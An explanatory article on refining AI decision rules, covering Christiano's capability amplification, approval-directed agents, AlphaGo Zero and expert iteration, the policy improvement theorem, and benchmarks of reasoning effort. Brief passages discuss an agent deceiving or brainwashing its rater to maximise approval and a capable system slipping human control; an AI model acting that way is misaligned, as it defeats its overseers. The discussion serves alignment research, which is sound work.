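# Improving a decision rule by longer thought, consulted copies and checked reasoning

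## What does it mean to refine a decision rule?

A decision rule is a mapping from what an agent observes to what it does or answers. Machine learning researchers call it a policy. A chess player's habits are one example, and a language model that turns questions into replies is another. Refining a decision rule means using the rule itself, with extra time or tools, to reach better decisions than it gives at the first try. People do this when they sleep on a choice or talk it over with someone. In AI safety, the idea has a more exact form. During the 2010s, the researcher Paul Christiano developed a proposal for training and supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors by strengthening a judge people already trust, one step at a time.

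Three techniques recur in this work and related work. An agent can think for longer, consult many copies of itself, some of which may run experiments, or build an enhanced version of itself and accept that version's conclusions only when the reasoning convinces the original. These related techniques come from separate sources, and nobody has published them as one algorithm.

### A one-minute prescription

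Suppose a doctor has one minute to choose a drug for an older patient with high blood pressure. She glances at the chart and prescribes her usual drug. That one-minute habit is the base rule (A), which is the decision rule before any refinement.

If she has an hour, she reads the whole chart, finds a poor kidney result from last spring, looks up how her usual drug behaves in patients with weak kidneys, and lowers the dose. She does this without retraining, through sixty one-minute acts of a kind she could already perform, each starting from the notes left by the previous one. The hour-long procedure is therefore an amplified rule, A⁺, which is a slower decision rule built by using the base rule, A, many times with extra time, memory or tools. Amplification is any procedure that turns A into A⁺. Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) describes long thought in much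 the same way, as applying a policy many times to update a workspace and so "think longer".

We could also give the doctor a hundred copies of herself. A copy is another run of the same decision rule, which may be given a different question or different information. One copy reads the drug trials, another calls the pharmacist, and another takes the patient's blood pressure again, first lying down and then standing. They all report to the doctor who signs the prescription. The new measurement may matter most, because she couldn't have obtained it just by thinking longer. But the copies all have the same medical training. If a lecturer once taught her something false about kidneys, they will all repeat it, and their agreement is about as much evidence as her own opinion.

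An enhanced version is a successor of the original that knows more or reasons better. For example, the same doctor after ten more years working only on kidney disease might recommend a drug that the original would never have considered. If the original simply obeyed, she would have no check on the advice. Under the technique, the specialist has to set out her reasoning in steps that the original can follow, and the prescription changes only if those steps convince the original. This is a real safeguard, but it has the obvious weakness that ten years of practice may also make a person better at sounding convincing.

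Longer thought and consulted copies both strengthen the judge. Checked reasoning leaves the judge unchanged and strengthens whoever presents arguments to her, so its success depends heavily on how well she can tell good arguments from bad ones when they come from a better reasoner.

No clinic has time to spend an hour on every prescription, let alone consult a hundred doctors. But after several hundred of these long deliberations, the doctor might learn to give in one minute the answer that the hour would have produced. Distillation does the same for machines by training a fast system to reproduce the output of a slow amplified one, or to produce output that the slow one approves. Christiano's model for it was AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained to play the board game Go through games against itself. The program learns two functions of the current position: p predicts which move the program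 will finally choose, and v predicts who will win. To pick a move, the program runs 1,600 steps of tree search, a look through possible continuations guided by p and v. Training then adjusts p to predict the search's choice without running the search. As p improves, so does the search that uses it, and p is then trained to match the improved search. In Christiano's terms, p and v together are A, the search is the amplification, and training p to bypass the search is the distillation.

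Go is a favorable case for refining a rule, though. Commenters on the post observed that a simulated game ends with a winner even when both sides play badly, so the search gets a correction from outside the rule. A doctor thinking at her desk has no such outside check until the patient comes back.

### Salt and sugar

In a small example from October 2016, Christiano starts with a question-answering system that replies "I don't know" when asked whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. A person then has twenty seconds to produce a better answer with the system's help (Christiano suggests eight hours for realistic cases). The person first asks how to quantify solubility, and the system replies that one measures how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. The person then asks how much table salt dissolves in a litre of water, and the system answers 360 grams.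 Asked the same about sugar, it answers 2 kilograms. Dividing 2,000 by 360 gives about 5.6, so the person reports that sugar is about six times more soluble than salt. The amplified rule's answer is defined as whatever the person has come up with when the time runs out.

The system could already supply both figures. It only needed to look them up separately and compare them. Amplification of this sort combines things a rule can already do separately, and it inherits any errors in them. If the system had put sugar at 200 grams, the same procedure would have led with equal confidence to the conclusion that salt is more soluble.

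A person chose the three questions and did the division, while the system served as a reference book, so a sceptic might also ask whether the system got any smarter. Christiano's definition allows this arrangement, since the procedure may run A any number of times, copy it, use other tools, and include people thinking for themselves. In his further schemes, A takes over the person's job. A leader running A creates subagents that also run A, asks them questions, and acts on the replies. In the recursive form, the subagents can create their own subagents. The simplest scheme has one helper, a copy that thinks about the situation first and gives the leader a hint. Christiano argues only that the pair has twice as long to think and that a hint better than none should not be hard to find.

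The task is to use a decision rule A to build a rule A⁺ that is strictly better than A. On Christiano's definition, one rule is at least as good as another if we would be at least as happy with it in any situation that we think might arise in practice. Some pairs cannot be ranked this way, for instance when one rule is better at medicine and the other at law. The definition ignores the resources each rule uses. In Christiano's running example, A needs one second per episode and A⁺ has a day, 86,400 times as long.

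There is good reason to doubt that any procedure can strengthen every decision rule with little time or computation. If one could, applying it repeatedly to a neural network with random weights would solve the whole problem of building a capable and well-behaved AI system. The gains probably come from a generous allowance of time and computation, and from a decent base rule, such as a person who works on a question for an hour. Christiano himself acknowledged in 2016 that capability amplification might turn out to be the original problem restated.

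### Judging what one could not have done

An overseer is a person or system that scores or approves another system's decisions. Much current training of language models relies on human overseers. People compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model toward the kind they prefer. This method works as long as they can tell which answers are better.

Christiano illustrates what happens past that point with an AI system that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with a physics argument nobody can follow. The overseer may approve the design and see how it turns out, or may reject everything humans do not understand and permanently give up much of what the system could do. Neither option is attractive. In a post for OpenAI, Christiano and Amodei described the aim of amplification as training on tasks "beyond human ability to directly perform or judge", with humans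 supervising indirectly. People handle pieces of a task small enough for them, and the combined results supply the training signal for the whole task.

The doctor's case shows how this aim might be achieved. She can probably supervise a colleague whose one-minute decisions are slightly better than hers if she has an hour to think, but not if she has only a minute. We could therefore train a fast system until it satisfies the doctor who has an hour. Given an hour of its own, that system may be a better judge than she was, and able to supervise a still better system. It is harder to know whether this would keep working for many rounds, because a small error in one round becomes part of the judge in the next.

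### From approval to amplification

The idea grew out of the difficulty of writing down a goal for a powerful AI system, since nobody can write down everything that people care about. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to get round this with an approach that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had named indirect normativity, which specifies what is good by describing how to find out. Christiano did not think the result was an adequate solution, and claimed only that it was, to his knowledge, the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences.

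His undated essay *Indirect decision theory* proposes judging single actions instead of whole worlds. Let U(w) be how good a person would judge a possible world w to be "after an idealized process of reflection", and let U′(a) be how good that person would judge an action a to be after the same reflection. An agent can then choose the action with the highest expected value of U′(a). Actions are more familiar than possible worlds, which are huge and strange. This approach also doesn't require anyone to settle beforehand how an agent should reason about the consequences of its choices, because the reflecting person can work that out too. The reflection has to be good enough to understand consequences, but only as good as the AI system itself, because a benefit couldn't guide the system's choice anyway if the system couldn't foresee the person approving of it. The essay is the clearest early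 source for using longer thought as a standard for judging decisions.

*Approval directed agents*, which Christiano posted in December 2014, turns the standard into a design. A human, Hugh, oversees an agent, Arthur. Before each action, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate every option if he considered it at length, then takes the option with the highest expected rating. Hugh actually rates few or no options. Because Arthur relies on predictions, the imagined Hugh can spend hours on a choice that Arthur makes in a fraction of a second, and can have powerful computers, many assistants and the benefit of hindsight.

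Arthur's choice depends heavily on how Hugh would rate the options. Suppose Arthur must decide whether to drive over a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to all others, driving has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01, so Arthur drives. Christiano's remedy is for Hugh to penalise a fatal crossing heavily and needless caution only slightly. If Hugh gave 0.995, say, to waiting at a sound bridge, the expected rating of waiting would be just over 0.995, which is higher than the 0.99 for driving, and Arthur would wait. Hugh could also reserve high ratings for crossings that Arthur knows to be safe.

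In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026), Steven Byrnes draws on an earlier analysis by Abram Demski to explain why we shouldn't simply reward an agent for the approval it ends up getting. An agent that maximises the rating it will eventually receive has a reason to deceive or brainwash the rater. An approval-directed agent evaluates the plan "brainwash Hugh" by the current standards of Hugh, its rater, who objects to being brainwashed.

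Christiano noted that the quality of the design's decisions cannot exceed the lesser of Arthur's ability and Hugh's. At chess, Arthur plays the moves that look good to Hugh, even when better ones exist. One way to raise this limit is to have Hugh rate smaller decisions, such as which line of play to explore next, and think hard about each. Billions of these careful choices might together produce play far better than Hugh's own. Another way is to let Arthur help Hugh with the rating, or even oversee a more powerful successor.

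Byrnes likes approval-direction but doubts that this way of raising the ceiling will work. A human cannot inspect the billions or trillions of plans that a capable system would consider, so a learned imitation of the human has to do it, and the imitation may judge plans differently from the human. The imitation is also as ignorant as the person it imitates. If a plan for new nanotechnology depends on a concept that the overseer has never met, the overseer cannot judge it. Christiano's reply to this second problem is amplification, which gives the hypothetical overseer the time and help to learn the concept. Byrnes does not believe that the resulting algorithms would be very capable, though he offers no finished alternative.

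Later in December 2014, Christiano developed the suggestion that Arthur could help Hugh, calling it approval-directed bootstrapping. While rating one of Arthur's proposals, Hugh may consult another instance of Arthur. Hugh oversees that instance with Arthur's help too, and so on. One can train such a system from examples by asking Hugh for a rating some of the time. Arthur is a poor assistant at first, but as he learns, the two of them oversee better, so later training data come from better judgment. Christiano had already written in *Approval directed agents* that this requires simple overseers to approve of the move to more powerful ones and to be able to recognise a suitable improvement when they see it.

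In 2016, Paul Christiano proposed ALBA, a scheme that combined amplification and training. That October, he posed capability amplification as a separate problem. He had earlier called it "bootstrapping" but dropped the word as too broad. The October post is the main source for the idea of consulted copies, which it describes as leaders and subagents. The agents can also run programs on a shared external memory, a first step toward copies that test things as well as talk.

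Checked reasoning has no founding text of this kind, although the October post names a closely related problem, how to evaluate experts' arguments quickly. Christiano thinks that problem contains most of the same difficulties. Debate, a training method in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge, is also related, and Christiano and Amodei noted its similarities to amplification. The underlying question also arises in the theory of self-modifying agents, where an agent needs some way to know that a change to its own reasoning is an improvement and preserves its goals.

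## When is the refined decision guaranteed to be better?

Thinking again does not always help, but the policy improvement theorem guarantees that the second decision is no worse than the first in one setting. In that setting, an agent meets a series of situations, earns a numerical reward for each action, and aims for a high total. The theorem is a basic result in reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn to choose actions that earn reward.

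### The policy improvement theorem

Let V(s) be the average total reward that the base rule A earns from situation s onward, and let Q(s, a) be the average total from taking action a in s and then following A. The amplified rule A⁺ computes Q(s, a) for each available action and takes the action with the highest value. This counts as amplification because computing Q(s, a) means running A forward from the result of each action. By the theorem, A⁺ earns at least as much on average as A from every starting situation.

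The proof is short. In any situation, A's own choice is one of the options that A⁺ compares, and that option is worth exactly V(s), so the best option cannot be worth less. Using A⁺ for one decision and A for the rest is therefore at least as good as using A throughout. The same comparison applies to whatever situation comes up next, so using A⁺ twice and then A is at least as good as using A⁺ once. Adding one decision at a time gives

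V(s) ≤ (A⁺ once, then A) ≤ (A⁺ twice, then A) ≤ … ≤ V⁺(s),

where V⁺(s) is the total when A⁺ makes every decision. The totals have to be finite, so either the task ends or later rewards count for less. The usual way to arrange this is to multiply a reward one step away by a number γ below 1, a reward two steps away by γ², and so on.

If A⁺ does no better than A from any situation, then no action anywhere beats A's choice, and A is already the best possible rule. If there are finitely many situations and actions, repeating the step leads to the best rule in finitely many rounds.

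Suppose the doctor's score is the patient's health after a year, from 0 to 100. One patient in five has weak kidneys. The usual dose leads to a score of 90 with sound kidneys and 20 with weak ones, while a lower dose leads to 70 and 80. At the first visit she can prescribe the usual dose, or order a kidney test and choose the dose afterwards. Testing lowers the score by 5 points because treatment starts later. Her base rule is to prescribe the usual dose at once, and still to prescribe it if a colleague has already ordered the test. At a first visit this rule scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 20 = 76 on average.

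In the first round, she values each choice assuming she will then follow her old habits. She would give the usual dose whatever the test result, so ordering the test looks pointless, and she values it at 76 − 5 = 71. But when she already has a poor result, the lower dose is worth 80 and the usual dose 20, so she switches to the lower dose for poor results. In the second round, the test is therefore worth 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 80 − 5 = 83, and she starts to order it.

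After one round, the doctor's score at a first visit was still 76. The theorem rules out a loss, but the first gains may come in situations the agent rarely meets. If the doctor had looked two decisions ahead, she would have found the value of the test in a single round.

### Search in Go and Hex

Game-playing programs look many decisions ahead. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero's tree search as a "policy improvement operator". Each of the search's 1,600 simulations follows a path through the tree of possible continuations, taking at every position the move with the highest sum of two numbers. One is the average evaluation of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. The other is a bonus, which is large if the network's first guess p gives the move a high probability and shrinks as the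 search tries the move more often. The search therefore starts with the moves that p rates highly and shifts toward those with high average evaluations. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and that evaluation enters the average of every move on the path. After the simulations, the program favours the moves it has visited most, and the network is trained so that p predicts these visit counts.

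Search makes the trained network much stronger. Silver and colleagues rated the network at 3,055 alone and 5,185 with search on the Elo scale, where a gap of 200 points corresponds to winning about three games in four. Even alone, it came close to AlphaGo Fan, the program that beat the European champion in 2015, which they rated at 3,144 with full search on 176 graphics processors. Training had evidently enabled the network to do in a single pass much of what slow search does.

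Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, independently developed the same method and called it expert iteration. They tested it on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. The expert is a slow tree search, and the apprentice is a fast neural network. The apprentice plays games against itself, the expert chooses moves in positions from those games, and a new apprentice learns to imitate those choices. The new apprentice then guides the expert's next search.

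In the game of Hex, a network trained to imitate a search that ran 10,000 simulations per move won 87 of 162 games against that search, so the fast network played about as well as the slow search. When the network was used to guide the search, the guided search beat the unguided one in 97% of games. Guidance made each simulation take about twice as long, but doubling the number of simulations in the unguided search gave it a win rate of only 56% against the original. At least in Hex, improving the base rule was a far better use of time than running the old one for longer.

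They also compared two ways to train the apprentice. One network learned only which move the search had chosen, while the other learned how the search had divided its simulations among all the moves. Both failed to predict the chosen move about 47% of the time, yet the second network was about 50 Elo points stronger. It had learned to avoid serious mistakes but made more minor ones, such as picking the wrong move out of two nearly equal ones. How often a fast rule departs from the slow one is therefore a poor measure of what distillation has lost.

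The theorem does not strictly cover either program, because the search explores only part of the tree, the network may misjudge positions, and the apprentice copies the expert imperfectly. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) classifies expert iteration as approximate policy iteration, with an improvement step that looks several moves ahead. Silver and colleagues claim only that the search "usually" selects much stronger moves than the network alone. The evidence for steady progress comes from experiments. DeepMind (2017) reported a small improvement in each iteration of AlphaGo Zero, and Anthony and colleagues saw consistent gains with little variation between training runs.

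### What a wrong estimate can cost

Go suits this method because each game has a definite winner and the program can compute exactly which position follows each move. In most real decisions, the objective or the estimates may be wrong.

The theorem guarantees a better score on the chosen objective, even if that objective is wrong. Suppose the doctor's score counted only the blood pressure reading. An improved rule would favour stronger doses, and some of her patients would develop kidney failure. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano accepts that a system using tree search to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not stay aligned, meaning it would not keep trying to do what its user wants. He hoped that "think longer" would work better as the improving step, provided the base rule started close enough to aligned.

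Wrong estimates can do harm even when the objective is right. Suppose an agent has an estimate of the best total obtainable from each situation, and no estimate is off by more than ε. It chooses the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and γ times the estimated value of what comes next. At worst it overrates the action it takes by γε and underrates the best action by γε, so one decision costs it at most 2γε. It may lose as much again at the next decision, discounted by γ, and so on. The total loss is at most

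2γε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2γε/(1 − γ).

*On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) includes a short proof of a version of this standard bound that also covers risk-averse agents. The bound is relative to the best possible rule. But if the estimates are of V(s), the value of continuing with the base rule, the same steps show that looking ahead can leave the agent worse off than under the base rule by up to 2γε/(1 − γ).

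With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the bound is 18, and a simple case comes close to it. A patient's blood pressure drug gives him a cough, which counts as a loss of 1.7 points a month. Another drug works equally well without the cough, and the doctor's base rule is to switch him at once. This rule loses nothing, so the true value of being on either drug is 0. Suppose she instead looks one month ahead with estimates of +1 for the old drug and −1 for the new one, each off by 1. Switching seems to be worth 0 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9, and waiting seems to be worth −1.7 + 0.9 × 1 = −0.8, so she waits. If nothing corrects her estimates, she waits every month, and the discounted losses add up to 1.7/(1 − 0.9) = 17 points, while the base rule would have lost none.

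This is close to the worst case, because the errors favour the wrong option every time. Random errors would do less damage, but still more than one might expect, because an agent that picks the option with the highest estimate tends to pick one that it has overrated. This tendency grows with the number of options it compares.

The bound is also too loose to be much use in long tasks. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, no total can exceed 10, so a guarantee of losing at most 18 adds no information. If γ is 0.99, totals can reach 100, and guaranteeing a loss below 10 requires estimates accurate to about 0.05.

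Looking further ahead helps if the agent knows exactly what its actions lead to, as a Go program does. After an exact search of ten steps, the error in the final estimate counts for only γ¹⁰ as much, and with γ = 0.9 and ε = 1 the bound falls from 18 to about 7. An imperfect model of the world pushes it the other way. *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that with a model error of α the loss from looking one step ahead is at most

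2(γε + α + γα(Vmax − Vmin)/2)/(1 − γ),

where Vmax − Vmin is the range of possible values. For a range of 10 and an α of 0.1, the bound rises from 18 to 29.

An agent may be unable to detect any of this itself. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) warns that reinforcement learning algorithms can settle on a poor policy without any diagnostic sign.

### Without a score

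When nobody can write down a reward, Christiano uses his ordering of rules by how happy we would be with each. He writes A ⪰ B when we would be at least as happy with A as with B. This notation comes from his October 2016 post, which he republished on the forum LessWrong as *Capability amplification* (2019).

This ordering leaves some pairs unranked, but so does the one in the theorem, where a rule counts as better only if it earns at least as much from every situation. That isn't a problem for the theorem, because A⁺ always ranks at or above the rule A it came from. There is no such proof for happiness, because nobody has a function Q that A⁺ could use to determine which of its options we would prefer.

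Christiano instead asks how far a given amplification procedure could take us. He considers a class of rules that run fast, such as those that a ten-layer neural network can compute. A fast rule C is reachable from A if A⁺ ⪰ C, or if C is reachable from some fast rule B that is itself reachable from A. Reaching C may take many rounds, and in each round the next fast rule can be any that the slow amplified rule matches or beats. This leaves room for losses in distillation. The doctor who learns to answer in one minute what used to take an hour may do slightly worse than she did in the hour, but she can still start the next round from there. Christiano starts from the empty rule, which never does anything. Its amplification is whatever people can do without AI help in the time allowed. Ideally, every fast rule would be reachable from the empty rule.

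Commenters found two problems with these definitions. Christiano also described reachability as a chain in which each rule is "no better than" the amplification of the one before. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that this differs from requiring A⁺ ⪰ B when some pairs are unranked. If A⁺ is the better doctor and B the better lawyer, B is "no better than" A⁺, so the chain could step from A to B and gain legal skill that amplification never produced. Requiring A⁺ ⪰ B rules out that step. Chris Leong pointed out that a worse rule may respond better to amplification than a better one, so a path to C may exist without anyone knowing which intermediate rules to train.

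An obstruction splits the fast rules into a lower and an upper group, such that no rule in the lower group has an amplification that matches or beats any rule in the upper group. More rounds of amplification do not help, because if A is in the lower group, every fast rule that A⁺ matches or beats is also in the lower group, and the same is true in each later round. Christiano's research goal was to find a procedure that reaches many rules and a matching obstruction that shows the procedure cannot reach any more.

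He gives one example that he can prove. Suppose a person's brain contains a random function f, which turns any string of 0s and 1s into a single 0 or 1. The only way to evaluate f is to read the string to this person, one digit per second, and ask for the result. If the amplification procedure lasts a day, the person can hear at most 86,400 digits. Let the lower group contain every fast rule that someone could build with access to f on strings up to that length. Amplifying one of these rules gives a rule with the same limit, because neither the original rule nor the person's help during the day provides any information about f on longer strings. Since f is random, its values on short strings don't help predict its value on a string of 86,401 digits, so even a billion copies of the rule could only guess it.

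How much this matters depends on what f contains. It wouldn't matter if f were just random digits. Christiano's worst case is that f contains knowledge about how to predict the world, because a system without it could lose out to one that has it. He is less worried if f contains facts about the person's values that take more than a day to draw out, because a capable system could still grasp that people want to avoid terrible outcomes, keep control of their machines and not fall behind competitors, and it could learn the rest later. One commenter replied that a system with a crude idea of what counts as terrible could still do catastrophic harm, since computers think faster than people and formal human control might not matter enough. This is a serious objection, because Christiano's answer depends on the system being cautious in the cases it understands least.

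It is much harder to show that an obstruction exists for realistic tasks, such as Christiano's example of a general relativity textbook written by people who each have one day and have never learned calculus. We also need to know what good behaviour would be in the upper group before we can tell that we have failed to reach it. Christiano asked whether we can sensibly define it at all.

### The fallback argument

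A⁺ is not guaranteed to be at least as good as A. Such a guarantee seems plausible because A⁺ can run A and repeat its answer whenever it finds nothing better. Christiano's remark that a hint better than none should not be hard to find is appealing for partly the same reason.

This argument is sound in the setting of the theorem and is central to the proof. A's choice is always on the list, and a correct Q selects it whenever no other option is better. But the doctor with the coughing patient also had her old choice on the list, and her estimates led her to pass over it.

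So the argument needs the extra premise that A⁺ can tell when to fall back on A's answer. Suppose A answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and longer thought changes the answer to 30 of them. The new answer is right in 10 of those cases, the old answer in 15, and neither in 5. If A⁺ always adopts the new answer, it gets 75 right, and if it never does, it gets 80. If it always chose correctly between the two, it would get 90. To beat A, A⁺ has to choose correctly in more than 60% of the 25 cases where the choice matters, so choosing only slightly better than chance would make it worse than A.

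In the salt and sugar example, a wrong figure for sugar would have replaced an honest "I don't know" with a confident mistake. Most of us would prefer "I don't know", but the person dividing one figure by the other would have no reason to go back to that answer.

An amplified rule also has to fall back in time. In Christiano's setup, a rule that has used up its day does nothing in response to any later observation. An amplified rule that spends the whole day on the first question can therefore do worse than a base rule that would have handled the whole series in a second.

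AlphaGo Zero falls back on its current expert unless a new one defeats it, according to Anthony and colleagues. They left this test out of their own program because it would have taken too much computation, and found that they did not need it. The test is trustworthy because the rules of Go determine the winner. A new player that passes is stronger over whole games, but not necessarily better in every position. A commenter named Hoagy suggested relaxing Christiano's ordering in a similar way, by asking how happy we would be with a rule on average over the situations we expect. An average is easier to test, but a rule that does well on average can still fail disastrously in a rare situation.

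Where no fixed rules determine which answer is better, someone has to compare the old answer with the new one. If A does it, the mistakes that produced a bad answer can also lead A to prefer it. A doctor with a false belief about kidneys might work out the right dose after an hour, check it against that belief, and go back to the wrong dose. We could have a more careful judge make the comparison, on the theory that comparing two answers is easier than coming up with a good one. Christiano suspects that this advantage is "probably only superficial" for evaluating experts' arguments. He reasons that once people can evaluate arguments reliably, they can construct good ones together much more easily. If he is right, a check good enough to make the fallback safe would already solve much of the problem of amplification.

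## How much does thinking longer help, and when does it hurt?

An agent that only thinks for longer gets no new evidence about the world, so any improvement has to come from better use of what it already has. It can often improve a lot this way, because many correct conclusions take more than one step to reach.

### What the extra time does

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and does roughly the same amount of computation for each one, however hard the question is. If it has to answer at once, it must do all the work within that amount. Suppose a patient's dose started at 40 mg, one doctor halved it, the next added 10 mg and another doubled the result. A model that writes "20, 30, 60" has replaced one hard step with several easy ones. These steps are serial, because each needs the result of the one before.

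Some tasks need many serial steps. In a zebra puzzle, the solver uses clues to work out, say, who lives in which house and what job each person has. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* that a model needs about 100 tokens to fill in each cell of the grid. At that rate, a five-by-five puzzle takes 2,500 tokens if nothing goes wrong, and an eight-by-eight puzzle takes 6,400. A model that has to stop after 500 will often have to guess.

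The steps help only if the agent keeps their results. ARC Prize, an organisation that runs reasoning benchmarks, tests AI systems on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reproduces some of the notes that the model wrote to itself during play. One entry was "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", where P is the player's position and "empty" means the player is carrying nothing. With this written down, the model doesn't have to reconstruct it at the next move.

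Extra time also lets an agent find and fix mistakes. If a chain of reasoning has 20 steps and each is right 98% of the time, the whole chain is right with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. If the agent checks every step and repairs half of the wrong ones, each step is right 99% of the time and the chain about 82%. But if the checking also spoils one correct step in a hundred, the two effects almost exactly cancel and the chain is back at 67%. Slightly worse checking would make the chain less reliable than no checking.

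### The value of one more step

The value of computation is the expected gain from one more step of thought, minus the cost of that step. Let U(a) be how good action a looks on the agent's present beliefs, and U(a | r) how good it looks once the step has produced a result r. If the step costs c, its value is

E[max U(a | r)] − max U(a) − c,

where each maximum is over the available actions and E is the average over the results that the agent thinks possible. The agent should keep thinking while this is positive and act once further thought is no longer worth its cost.

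The doctor from the earlier example has a patient with a one-in-five chance of weak kidneys, and the usual dose scores 76 on average. This time she can't order a test, but she thinks there is a 60% chance that the patient's old chart contains a kidney result. If it does, she has a 50% chance of finding it in each ten minutes of reading. Finding it would raise the average score by 12, to 88, entirely because patients with weak kidneys would score 80 on the lower dose instead of 20 on the usual one. Each ten minutes of reading lowers the score by 2 points because it delays treatment.

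The first ten minutes have a 30% chance of success, so they are worth 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 points, or 1.6 after subtracting 2 points for the time. If she finds nothing, her estimate that the chart contains a result should fall from 60% to about 43%. Another ten minutes are then worth about 2.6 points, which is still more than 2. If she again finds nothing, the estimate falls to about 27% and the next ten minutes are worth only 1.6 points. She should then stop and prescribe the usual dose, even though there is still more than one chance in four that the result is in the pages she hasn't read.

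Horvitz (1990), in *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources*, built a program called Protos that monitors its own progress and estimates the best moment to stop computing and act. He examined its behaviour on decisions in critical-care medicine, where the harm of delay can depend on the condition being diagnosed. In one of its patient models, the decay constant for the harm of waiting is ten times larger for left-ventricular failure, a form of heart failure, than for hypovolemia, a shortage of blood volume. An hour of careful diagnosis might be sensible for a patient who probably has hypovolemia but disastrous for one who has left-ventricular failure.

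An agent that considers only what the next step of thought would gain by itself can stop too early, because a step may help only in combination with a later one. The doctor at first saw no point in the kidney test for the same reason. Looking further ahead avoids this mistake but takes time. Horvitz found that using some of a limited budget to decide how to think can be worthwhile, and he concentrated on analyses quick enough to run after the problem has arrived.

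By the fallback argument, a step of thought never has negative value in this formula, leaving aside the time and other resources it uses. But this result depends on the assumption that the agent revises its beliefs correctly. An agent that mistakes a bad reason for a good one can expect every further step to improve its decision when the step actually makes it worse.

### The same model at several effort settings

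Many language models now have an effort setting that controls how much they reason before they answer. Comparing the same model at several settings shows what longer thought adds to a given base rule, which comparing two different models can't show.

ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 at six settings and with two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects the model to the game. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that they fit.

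| Effort | Standard harness | Cost of the Standard run | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% |
| max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% |

With the Standard harness, the score rises by 16 points from medium to high effort, by 4.5 from high to xhigh and by 3.4 from xhigh to max, so the curve starts to flatten at high. Strangely, the score at low effort is half the score with no reasoning. ARC Prize does not explain this dip, and one score per setting is not enough to tell whether it would recur in a second run.

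The maximum reasoning setting also costs about half as much as no reasoning. Presumably the model needed fewer moves when it thought harder about each one, although the lower cost alone doesn't prove this. If so, the doctor's calculation above, which always subtracts something for thought, is too pessimistic for long tasks, where planning can save more time than it takes.

Better memory helped far more than greater effort. At the "none" setting, switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter raised the score by 61.5 points, while going from none to max within the Standard harness raised it by 27.5. When both harnesses solved a game at the same setting, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens. An agent that forgets what it has worked out has to spend much of its extra time working it out again. OpenAI's earlier *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports the same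 pattern for another of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored roughly three times as high and thought less before each action when it kept its reasoning and condensed its history. OpenAI has an interest in a test arrangement that suits its models, but ARC Prize's own measurements of Astra support the same conclusion.

The scores in the last column are all so close to 100% that they reveal almost nothing about the effect of effort. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed GPT-6.2 at 100% on ARC-AGI-3 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at just over 99%, so the benchmark now reveals little about the strongest models. A curve can flatten because more thinking no longer helps or because the test has no harder questions left.

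Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 shows a similar flattening on two older sets of visual puzzles. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scores 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at both high and maximum effort, while its score on the harder ARC-AGI-2 rises from 88.3% to 90.4%. Of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the model solved eight at maximum effort that it had missed at high effort, but missed three that it had solved at high effort. On the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, it solved no additional puzzles at maximum effort and missed one that it had solved at high effort. Some of these changes are due to chance, since a model may give different answers on two runs at the same setting, but a user who switches from high to maximum effort should still expect a few right answers to become wrong.

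The returns also diminish on longer practical work. Agents' Last Exam tests AI systems on extended professional tasks from 55 fields, and OpenAI reports a best score of 53.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Medium effort scored only 1.7 points less, calculated from the leads over a rival model that OpenAI gives for both settings. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the usual pattern across models as "asymptotic behavior as thinking time increases", meaning that scores approach a limit.

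### Tasks on which more reasoning lowers accuracy

Gema and colleagues looked for tasks on which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer, a pattern they call inverse scaling. In the simplest task, they mentioned two objects, such as an apple and an orange, then added one to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, or pieces of computer code, and finally asked how many fruits there were. The answer is always 2.

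Researchers varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the controlled setup, they asked the model for more or less reasoning, using phrases from "don't think" to "ultrathink" and a token budget. In the natural setup, they took five answers to each question without mentioning length and ranked them from shortest to longest.

With mathematical distractors, Claude Opus 4 scored nearly 100% when it reasoned little and around 85–90% when it reasoned at length, in both setups. With code distractors, its score fell to about 80% in the controlled setup. DeepSeek R1, another reasoning model, fell from 70% to 30% with five mathematical distractors, but only in the natural setup. In the written reasoning, the model often focused on the irrelevant details, considered the simple answer, and then went back to the details.

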